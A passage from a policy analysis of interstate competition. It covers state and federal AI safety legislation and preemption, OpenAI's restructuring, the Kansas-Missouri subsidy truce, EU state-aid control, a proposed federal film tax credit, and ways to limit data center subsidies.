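Cary's argument requires that companies can cheaply change which state's corporate law governs them by reincorporating. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, Tesla reincorporated in Texas that June. Other companies left or considered leaving, and Delaware responded in March 2025 with a law that made it harder for shareholders to sue controlling owners. AI developers can't put the same pressure on California over its AI safety law, because reincorporating elsewhere would not affect whether the law applies to them.

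Romano's argument requires that the people a bad law hurts can lower the company's share price, as shareholders can. Someone who loses their savings in a cyberattack carried out with an AI model can affect the developer's share price only through a lawsuit. If a developer's state of incorporation did determine which AI safety law applied to it, Cary's prediction would be more plausible than Romano's.

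Delaware still had a say in how OpenAI is governed. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later wanted to restructure its business arm so it could raise money more easily. Delaware's attorney general supervises charities incorporated there, and California's supervises charitable assets in that state, so OpenAI needed both not to object. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

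The two attorneys general accepted a revised plan that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a public purpose. The foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. Delaware earns money from companies that incorporate there, but it still imposed conditions on OpenAI. OpenAI could not easily have left to avoid them, because both offices already supervised the charity's assets.

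California also used the negotiations to keep OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives discussed leaving the state if the restructuring failed, which the company denied. The agreement Attorney General Rob Bonta announced included a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. The state gave up no money for that promise, though nobody outside the talks knows whether it accepted weaker conditions in return.

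### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can end both the patchwork of state AI laws and any race between states to weaken them by passing a law that overrides them. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Supporters tried that autumn to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill, and members of Congress wrote to their leaders to oppose it (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). The defense bill passed without it.

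Trump then issued the December executive order. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to withhold some federal grants, including broadband money, from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. Colorado has been affected most directly so far.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules with a limit on state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft targeted laws that specifically regulate model development. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are such laws.

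More than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) asked Congress to remove that clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), so the division was more between state and federal lawmakers than between parties. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet for advanced AI, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would still override some state safeguards, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

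Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The position had changed again by December 4, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals. None would override stronger state laws, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

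| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
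| Republican backing | Maloy | None | None; Obernolte is still in talks |

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others, and would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling on what states require. If Congress required an audit every two years as a floor, Illinois could keep its annual audits, and no state could attract a developer by requiring fewer than one every two years. If the requirement were a ceiling, Illinois would have to give up its annual audits. The three December proposals set floors, while the June draft would have worked largely as a ceiling for three years. Companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws want a ceiling, because a floor leaves them with up to fifty stricter laws to follow.

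The shift toward floors may not last. Congress will be less likely to pass a ceiling once Democrats take control in January, but any bill still needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The administration has also begun regulating without a new law. Its Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act early in 2027, most of it would take effect 18 months later, so California, New York and Illinois would have the main safety statutes for AI developers until at least the middle of 2028.

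## Agreements and higher-level rules that limit subsidy contests

States that want to stop bidding against each other need some assurance that their rivals will stop too. Several groups of states have tried to provide that assurance, as have the European Union, Canada and Australia. How well such an arrangement holds depends on whom it binds, whether others can see a breach, what consequences a breach brings, and how easily a member can leave. The best-known American attempt, around Kansas City, lasted six years.

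### The Kansas City border war

The Kansas City area has about 2.3 million people, some 60 percent of them in Missouri, and a road median marks much of the state line, according to ABC News' *A Missouri mayor says a fight over jobs is back on*. A company there can change states by moving a few miles, and its staff can keep their homes. In 2011 Kansas promised the movie theater chain AMC more than $40 million to move its headquarters from downtown Kansas City, Missouri, to a suburb just over the line.

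The Hall Family Foundation, a local charity, found that the two states gave up about $330 million in tax revenue on such moves in the 2010s and got few if any new jobs, according to Johnson County Post's *Chiefs, Lockton deals signal crumbling of 'border war' truce*. The law firm Vorys attributed $184 million of the spending to Kansas. Some of the money probably didn't affect companies' decisions to move. An executive of CBIZ, a financial services company, said the firm had planned its move to Missouri before it applied for incentives.

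It is odd that the states spent so much, because neither had much to lose. When a company moves across State Line Road, most of its workers still live and shop where they did before. Each state could have let the other pay and kept much of the benefit. Political credit may explain why they didn't. Kansas paid more to companies from Kansas City, Missouri, than to companies from farther away, which would have brought new jobs to the region.

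In 2014 Missouri passed a law offering to stop recruiting Kansas companies if Kansas stopped recruiting Missouri's, but Kansas did not reciprocate. *Closer to a Truce in an Economic Development Border War* (Brasuell, 2016) reports that Kansas Governor Sam Brownback proposed in 2016 that the states stop recruiting each other's companies in nine counties. The two sides did not agree on terms.

### The truce of 2019

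New governors from opposing parties finally reached an agreement in 2019. Missouri's Mike Parson signed a law in June that barred state incentives for companies moving from the Kansas side, and Laura Kelly of Kansas issued a matching executive order on August 2, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Kansas and Missouri End Tax Break Border War Over Jobs* (2019). The governors' agreement covers four counties in Missouri and three in Kansas (KC Chamber, 2019). It applies to businesses that qualify for each state's main job subsidy program, but not to shops, hotels or local services.

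A company that moved could still get state incentives for "net new jobs". If a Missouri business with 100 jobs moved to Kansas and hired 50 more people, Kansas could subsidize only the 50 new jobs.

Local tax breaks were harder to settle. The Kansas constitution limits cities and counties to ten years of property tax abatement, as the Kansas Governor's Office pointed out, and Missouri's local governments could offer more. Kelly's order threatened to end the deal if they kept doing so, according to Southeast Missourian's *Kansas, Missouri truce over jobs conflict appears shaky*. The city council of Kansas City, Missouri, later joined the truce. Even then, officials exempted a downtown headquarters for the investment firm Waddell & Reed, which was leaving a Kansas suburb with $62 million in Missouri state incentives, because planning had begun before the truce, the local public radio station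 KCUR reported. (A merger later ended that project.)

For some time, economists in the region believed the truce was working. But the only penalty for breaking it was that the other state might do the same. Leaving was also easy, because Missouri's law had an expiry date and a Kansas governor could cancel the executive order at any time.

### Stadiums and an insurance broker

In April 2024 voters in Jackson County, Missouri, rejected a tax that would have helped keep the Chiefs football team and the Royals baseball team at their stadiums. Within months Kansas lawmakers created a subsidy for teams that build stadiums in Kansas. In response, Missouri Governor Mike Kehoe signed a law providing hundreds of millions of dollars in aid, according to *Missouri governor signs stadium aid package*.

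Missouri's side of the truce then lapsed in August 2025. Both chambers passed versions of Senate Bill 10, which included a renewal, but never reconciled them, according to *Border War Is Back On* by the Show-Me Institute, a free-market think tank in Missouri. The Kansas City council voted unanimously in September to leave the truce, KCUR reported in *Kansas City, Missouri, pulls out of 'border war' truce* (2025).

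That December the Chiefs announced that they would move to Kansas. Public money will cover an estimated 60 percent of the project, which includes a $3 billion domed stadium. Kelly now describes it as a $4 billion deal, so the public share may be about $2.4 billion, more than seven times what both states spent on office moves in the 2010s. Kansas officials say the truce never covered the teams. They may be right about the wording, since the agreement focused on ordinary job subsidies and Kansas is paying with bonds that will be repaid from the area's sales tax. But if the truce leaves out the largest prize in the region, Missouri has little reason to keep it.

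Wyandotte County, which will host the Chiefs stadium, sued the state in October 2026, alleging that the state had exceeded its powers (Hawley-Bates, 2026, *Wyandotte County gives tax money to Chiefs stadium*). The county and the state settled within weeks. The county pledged local sales tax and part of its hotel tax from the stadium area, and its mayor got a voting seat on the authority in charge (Salina Post, 2026, *CHIEFS move into Kansas clears another hurdle*).

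The insurance broker Lockton is a closer test of the truce's terms. It plans to move about 1,500 jobs from Missouri to Leawood, Kansas, and add about 500. Tuohey, in *The Border War Truce's Predictable (and Predicted) Problem*, puts the incentives at $125 million, and the Johnson County Post puts them at $150 million. Kelly says the deal respects the truce because Kansas is not paying for existing jobs. But if the incentives were only for the 500 new jobs, they would come to at least $250,000 per job, which is hard to believe. Much of the package comes from the city of Leawood, and Kelly's order covers only state incentives. Tuohey had warned in 2019 that a growing company could use hiring it already planned to qualify for a subsidized move.

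Kelly's office says she still intends to follow the truce. Her last term ends in January, and her successor will decide whether to keep the order.

### Other pacts between governors

New York, New Jersey and Connecticut agreed in 1991 to stop luring companies from one another. The agreement had no penalties, and in 1996 New Jersey began a program of cash grants for new jobs, which it used to bring financial firms across the river from Manhattan. The National Governors' Association adopted voluntary guidelines against bidding wars in 1993, but states continued to compete for companies with subsidies.

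Breaches were easy to see in all these cases, because a headquarters can't move in secret, but the pacts had no penalty for breaking them. A governor who attracts a company gets the credit immediately, while the damage to the agreement falls mostly on later governors.

### The proposed interstate compact

An interstate compact would be harder to abandon than a governor's promise because each state enacts it as law. Boondoggle's *One for All, and All Against Corporate Tax Breaks*, a newsletter post from soon after the Kansas City truce, counted 13 states with bills to join such a compact. The bills would bar states from using targeted tax breaks to lure companies from each other, but only once every state had joined. The post conceded that there was no chance of every state joining soon.

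The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Agreement to Phase Out Corporate Incentives Compact Act* (2026), introduced on January 28, needs only two states to take effect. Member states and their local governments could not subsidize a private business to support "a specific industry or company", or to entice a business to open a new facility or move one from another member state. Under the bill, subsidies include grants, favorable bonds, tax breaks and anything else that lowers what a business or class of businesses pays the government compared with "others similarly situated".

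Film credits and Louisiana's deal with Meta would almost certainly fall under that ban. Data center exemptions probably would too, but a court would first have to decide whether data centers are similarly situated to retailers, which pay sales tax on their computers, or to factories, which pay none on their machines.

Each state's attorney general would enforce the compact. Since attorneys general usually defend their own state's programs, the bill also lets a taxpayer from any member state sue in any member state's courts to force an attorney general to act. That is stronger than anything in the Kansas City truce. But the bill doesn't require companies to repay illegal subsidies, and it includes no fines.

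The compact also has no rule on withdrawal. In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the Supreme Court let New Jersey leave a compact on policing the New York harbor over New York's objection, because that compact did not address withdrawal and required both states to carry out its terms indefinitely. A state could probably leave this one on the same grounds by repealing its own law.

The two-state trigger also has a drawback. If only Rhode Island and Delaware joined, both would have to end their targeted subsidies while the other 48 states continued theirs. No state appears to have enacted any version of the compact, and the Rhode Island bill went to a House committee the day it was introduced.

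### European control of state aid

European Union countries also compete for companies, but under their treaties a government must get the European Commission's approval before paying a subsidy that favors particular companies or industries and could affect trade within the Union. If a government pays without approval, the Commission can order it to recover up to ten years of payments from the company, with interest. The Union's Court of Justice can fine a country that refuses.

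In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion from Apple for favorable tax rulings. Ireland fought the order alongside Apple because it valued its reputation with investors more than the money. The Court of Justice ruled against them in September 2024, and Ireland had to collect more than €14 billion, including interest. American states and the companies they subsidize face nothing comparable.

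The rules also restrict what the Commission can approve. Aid for new investment goes mainly to poorer regions and is capped at a share of the cost that falls as projects get larger. The Commission rejects aid that causes a company to move an activity from one member country to another. Companies generally have to apply before they start work. The same requirement in Illinois would have ruled out the higher film credit for productions already under way when the governor signed it.

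The system has gaps, some of them large:

- **General tax cuts.** A country can set a low tax rate for every company, as Ireland has, because that favors nobody in particular. Proving favoritism is also difficult. The Commission lost similar cases over tax rulings for Fiat and Amazon in Luxembourg.
- **Small and routine aid.** Most measures need no individual approval if they meet standard conditions, so the Commission checks them only afterward, if at all.
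- **Exceptions in a crisis.** The Commission loosened the rules after Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany and France accounted for more than three quarters of the aid it approved under the looser rules in 2022, so the richest treasuries gained the most.
- **Rivals outside the Union.** Since 2023 a member has been able to match some foreign subsidies for clean technology. Germany used this in 2024 to give €902 million to the battery maker Northvolt, which had considered building in the United States. Northvolt's Swedish parent went bankrupt in 2025.

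The Commission has separate rules for film, which it last revised in 2013. Public aid may generally cover up to half of a film's budget, or 60 percent if producers from several member countries share the project. Difficult works, such as low-budget films, can get more. The film has to qualify as a cultural product under criteria that each country sets.

The rules also limit how much local spending a country can demand in return for aid. A country that gives €2 million to a €10 million film may require the producer to spend up to €3.2 million there, or 160 percent of the aid. No country may demand more than 80 percent of the budget, and the producer must be free to spend the rest elsewhere in the Union. American states that pay only for spending within their borders do the opposite.

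The European Union's 50 percent limit on film aid is higher than almost any American state's offer. In 2012 the Commission proposed much lower limits on aid for big foreign productions, to stop members from outbidding each other for Hollywood films. It dropped the proposal after governments and producers objected. The rules therefore cap film subsidies but do not stop members from competing with them. Ireland, Hungary and the Czech Republic now attract American productions with incentives of about 25 to 32 percent, well below the limit.

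American states compete for data centers by exempting their equipment from sales tax. This kind of tax break barely exists in Europe, for a reason unrelated to subsidy control. European countries charge value-added tax instead of sales tax, and businesses generally get back the value-added tax they pay on equipment. Because this relief goes to companies in every industry, while most American states limit theirs to certain industries, no European country can use it to outbid another.

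### Canada and Australia

Canada's provinces agreed on a code of conduct for incentives in 1995 and carried it into the Canadian Free Trade Agreement of 2017. A province may not offer an incentive that is conditional on a company moving an existing operation from another province and would directly cause the move, unless the province can show that the company was about to leave Canada. For new investment, the provinces promise only to try to avoid bidding wars.

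The code has not restrained provinces' competition for film shoots, because a shoot is not an existing operation. British Columbia raised its main tax credit for foreign productions from 28 to 36 percent of local labor costs at the start of 2025, partly to compete with Ontario and Quebec.

In 2003, all of Australia's states and territories except Queensland agreed not to use subsidies to move companies around the country, and to share information about companies that asked for subsidies. This sharing, which the American pacts neglected, let governments check whether a company's claimed rival offer was real. The agreement was renewable and ran until 2011. Its members had no way to punish a breach, and Queensland's absence gave them a continuing reason to leave.

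### What American courts and Congress could do

The US Constitution prevents states from discriminating against interstate commerce. The main test of whether this rule limits subsidies to companies was a case over about $280 million in tax breaks that DaimlerChrysler received for a Jeep plant in Toledo, Ohio. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down one of the tax breaks, an investment tax credit. If two companies owed Ohio the same tax and one expanded in Ohio while the other expanded in Michigan, only the first would have received the credit, so Ohio was using its tax on existing business to discourage investment elsewhere. The court upheld the property tax exemption, which spared the company only the tax on the new plant itself.

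In *DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* (2006), the Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's ruling without deciding whether the credit was legal. It held that the Ohio taxpayers who sued could not show an injury, because tax breaks might raise revenue by attracting business, and if they lowered it, nobody could know whether legislators would raise these taxpayers' taxes as a result. Evaluators still argue about the first of those doubts, the but-for question. Since then, taxpayers have had almost no way to challenge such subsidies in federal court, although a rival company might be able to. A data center sales tax exemption would also be hard to attack under the appeals court's reasoning, because it resembles the property tax exemption that the appeals court upheld.

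State constitutions can impose stronger limits. Arizona's constitution forbids gifts of public money to companies, and the state supreme court ruled in 2021 that a city can't justify a subsidy by the jobs and tax revenue it hopes to gain. The city must get something of comparable value directly from the company. This rule binds only Arizona's governments, and the state still exempted data centers from sales tax for years.

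Congress has the clearest power to limit subsidy contests. In the 1990s, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis urged it to end what they called the economic war among the states. Representative David Minge of Minnesota introduced a bill in 1999 to tax companies on the targeted subsidies they received, but it did not pass.

Such a tax would make each dollar of subsidy worth less to the company. In the earlier example, a factory is worth $8 million to State A and $5 million to State B, and the company would earn an extra $2 million in State B because power is cheaper there. With open bidding, State A wins by paying about $7 million. If the federal government took half of every subsidy, State A's best offer of $8 million would leave the company only $4 million. State B could match that by offering $4 million, since the company would keep $2 million of it and save $2 million on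 power.

The company would build in State B, where the total value is $1 million lower. But State B would keep $1 million and the federal government would collect $2 million, so governments would end up with $3 million instead of $1 million. A 100 percent tax would end the bidding.

Federal tax law already does a little of this. Since 2017, a company that receives a cash grant from a state usually has to count it as income. A tax exemption has a similar effect, because a profitable company that pays less state tax also has less to deduct from its federal income. Of the $58 million that Walczak's $1 billion data center saves in its first year, about $12 million could go to the federal government at the 21 percent corporate rate, so the company would gain only about $46 million of what the state gives up.

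Congress could also attach conditions to federal money. Federal rules already bar cities from using community development grants to attract a plant if the move would cost another area a significant number of jobs. Extending that restriction to state subsidies would be a much larger step, and states would probably challenge it in court.

### A federal film credit on top of the state credits

A bill now before Congress would add money to the film contest. H.R. 10582, introduced on September 24, would give producers a federal tax credit worth 20 percent of what they pay for work done in the United States on a feature film, pilot or television season, according to Henderson (2026), in *Film Tax Credit Bill Gets a Lame Duck Push*. The rate rises in steps of 5 percentage points, to at most 30 percent, for:

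- independent producers
- filming in poor rural areas or disaster areas
- bringing work back from overseas
- spreading work across at least ten states

To qualify for the credit, a project would have to cost more than $1 million and do at least 75 percent of its main filming in the country. The credit would be transferable, and projects could claim it in addition to state credits.

The federal credit would not change which state is cheapest, because it pays the same base rate everywhere. Suppose a production spends $4 million on wages. Georgia's 30 percent credit is worth $1.2 million, and a 20 percent federal credit would add $800,000. In Wyoming, which has no state incentive, the producer would get only the $800,000. Georgia's advantage is $1.2 million with or without the federal credit. Wyoming dropped its incentive in 2017, and Kelly Eastes of the Casper film office hopes a federal credit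 would make the state "at least a little competitive", according to Variety's *Hollywood's Push for Federal Film Tax Credit* (2026). The rural bonus might help a little, but rural Georgia could qualify for it too.

The bill's credit could cost some states more. If it brings $1 billion of additional production to Georgia, the state's uncapped credit would cost up to $300 million more. The bill would also give states more productions to compete for, and it has no provision for them to lower their own credits in return.

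Supporters of a federal film incentive are more concerned about other countries. "No single state can outbid a foreign government on its own," said Representative Laura Friedman, a California Democrat, who counts 65 countries with incentives that the United States doesn't match (Fuster, 2026, *Inside the Rush to Secure the Federal Film Tax Credit*). Senator Adam Schiff, who leads the Senate bill with Republican Tim Scott, says 45 percent of American films and scripted shows were shot overseas in 2025, up from about a third in 2022. *With Trump's backing, a federal film incentive gains ground in Georgia* (Sicurella, 2026) lists Hungary, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Australia among Georgia's rivals.

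This argument is better than the one for state credits, because a shoot that returns from Budapest adds to the national economy, unlike one that only moves between states. But the industry is also struggling because studios are making fewer productions after the streaming boom, as Sicurella points out, and a wage credit does little about that. Thom's studies found no sign that foreign incentives had reduced American film employment, though his data end before the recent decline.

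The federal government is also more likely than a state to recover its money, because it collects far more tax on wages. A worker who earns $100,000 generates roughly $28,000 in federal income and payroll taxes, and the credit on those wages would be $20,000. The credit would break even if about 70 percent of the jobs would not otherwise have existed. At 30 percent, the government would recover about 42 cents per dollar. President Donald Trump, who supports the bill, says the cost would come back "tenfold". That would require $200,000 in tax for every $100,000 of wages, so the credit would have to generate a great deal of extra activity elsewhere.

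Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates in *Federal Film Tax Credit Could Cost Up to $50 Billion* (2026) that the credit could cost $3.3 billion to $4.9 billion a year. The $50 billion in the title is roughly the higher figure over ten years. Michel also calls on states to repeal their own programs. Tracy Gordon of the Tax Policy Center notes that the bill has no cap, so the cost would depend on how much producers film.

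The industry's forecast is much more favorable. The Motion Picture Association commissioned a study from the consulting firm Olsberg SPI that projects $125.3 billion of additional production spending and an average of 143,500 full-time jobs a year through 2035, according to *Federal Film Tax Credit Could Add $125B in Production Spending, Study Says* (2026). If the credit began in 2027 and cost what Michel expects, each dollar of credit would have to bring in about $3 to $4 of new spending to meet that forecast. The Illinois increase would bring in less than $2 per dollar even if it raised filming by a fifth.

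The bill is still in the House Ways and Means Committee. Supporters hope to attach it to a year-end spending bill. *Lawmakers Scramble to Pass US Film Tax Credit After Midterms* (Fuster, 2026) describes this as its best chance. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat on the committee who supports the bill, called the odds of any tax bill passing before the new year "pretty low". If Congress doesn't act by early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

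### What could work for data centers

Most of these agreements were designed to stop companies from moving offices and factories. They would cover almost no data centers, because nearly all data centers are new facilities.

| Mechanism | Are breaches easy to see? | Cost of a breach | Leaving | Would it cover a new data center? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas-Missouri truce | Yes, though "new jobs" are disputed | Retaliation | Easy | No |
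| Rhode Island's compact bill | Partly | A lawsuit, no repayment required | Probably easy | Probably |
| European state aid control | Mostly | The company repays with interest | Only by leaving the Union | Yes, if the aid is selective |
| Canada's code | Yes | A trade dispute | Possible with notice | Only a promise to avoid bidding wars |
| Australia's agreement | Yes, members shared information | None | Easy | Not its main purpose |
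| Federal tax on subsidies (proposed) | Yes, if companies must report them | The tax itself | Not possible for a state | Yes |

States that agreed to limit data center subsidies could track the projects fairly easily, because few companies build them and a $10 billion campus is hard to hide. The subsidy terms are easier to hide, since some states don't report the tax revenue they forgo and some local officials sign nondisclosure agreements. An agreement would therefore need common reporting before it could limit subsidies, much as Australia's states shared what companies asked of them.

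But a few large buyers can also break an agreement. The Kansas City truce held for many ordinary companies but failed over a football team, because winning the team was worth more than keeping the truce. A $10 billion data center could tempt a governor in the same way, and Amazon or Meta could offer one to the first member to break the agreement.

States that share a power grid could be a sensible group for an agreement. The 13 states in the PJM region share the cost of each other's data centers through their electricity bills, so Ohio has a direct interest in what Indiana offers. Ohio and Illinois have paused new exemptions and Virginia has taxed the centers' electricity, so these states would give up less by agreeing to a joint limit on new exemptions than they would have two years ago. Existing centers could keep their contracts.

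A regional agreement would work best for colocation centers, because they have to stay near their customers. It would do much less to keep centers for training AI models in the region. Texas, most of which has its own grid, could take those projects without joining an agreement. So an agreement among states on the PJM grid might lower the subsidies they pay for data centers they would get anyway, but they might also lose some of the largest ones.

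Twenty-four states, including Ohio, Indiana, Kentucky and New Jersey, also belong to the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, which sets common definitions of what states tax or exempt. Members can still choose whether to tax servers, and Texas, Virginia and Pennsylvania are not members. But a common definition of data center equipment would let states compare their exemptions and promise to end them on the same date.

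Only a federal rule could bind Texas. A federal tax on subsidies would be easier to apply to data centers than to most industries, because a few large companies receive most of the money and already file detailed federal returns. Congress would first have to decide whether a sales tax exemption on servers counts as a subsidy. If Congress instead exempted business equipment from sales tax nationwide, as European countries in effect do, states could no longer use that exemption to compete, but they would permanently lose the revenue.
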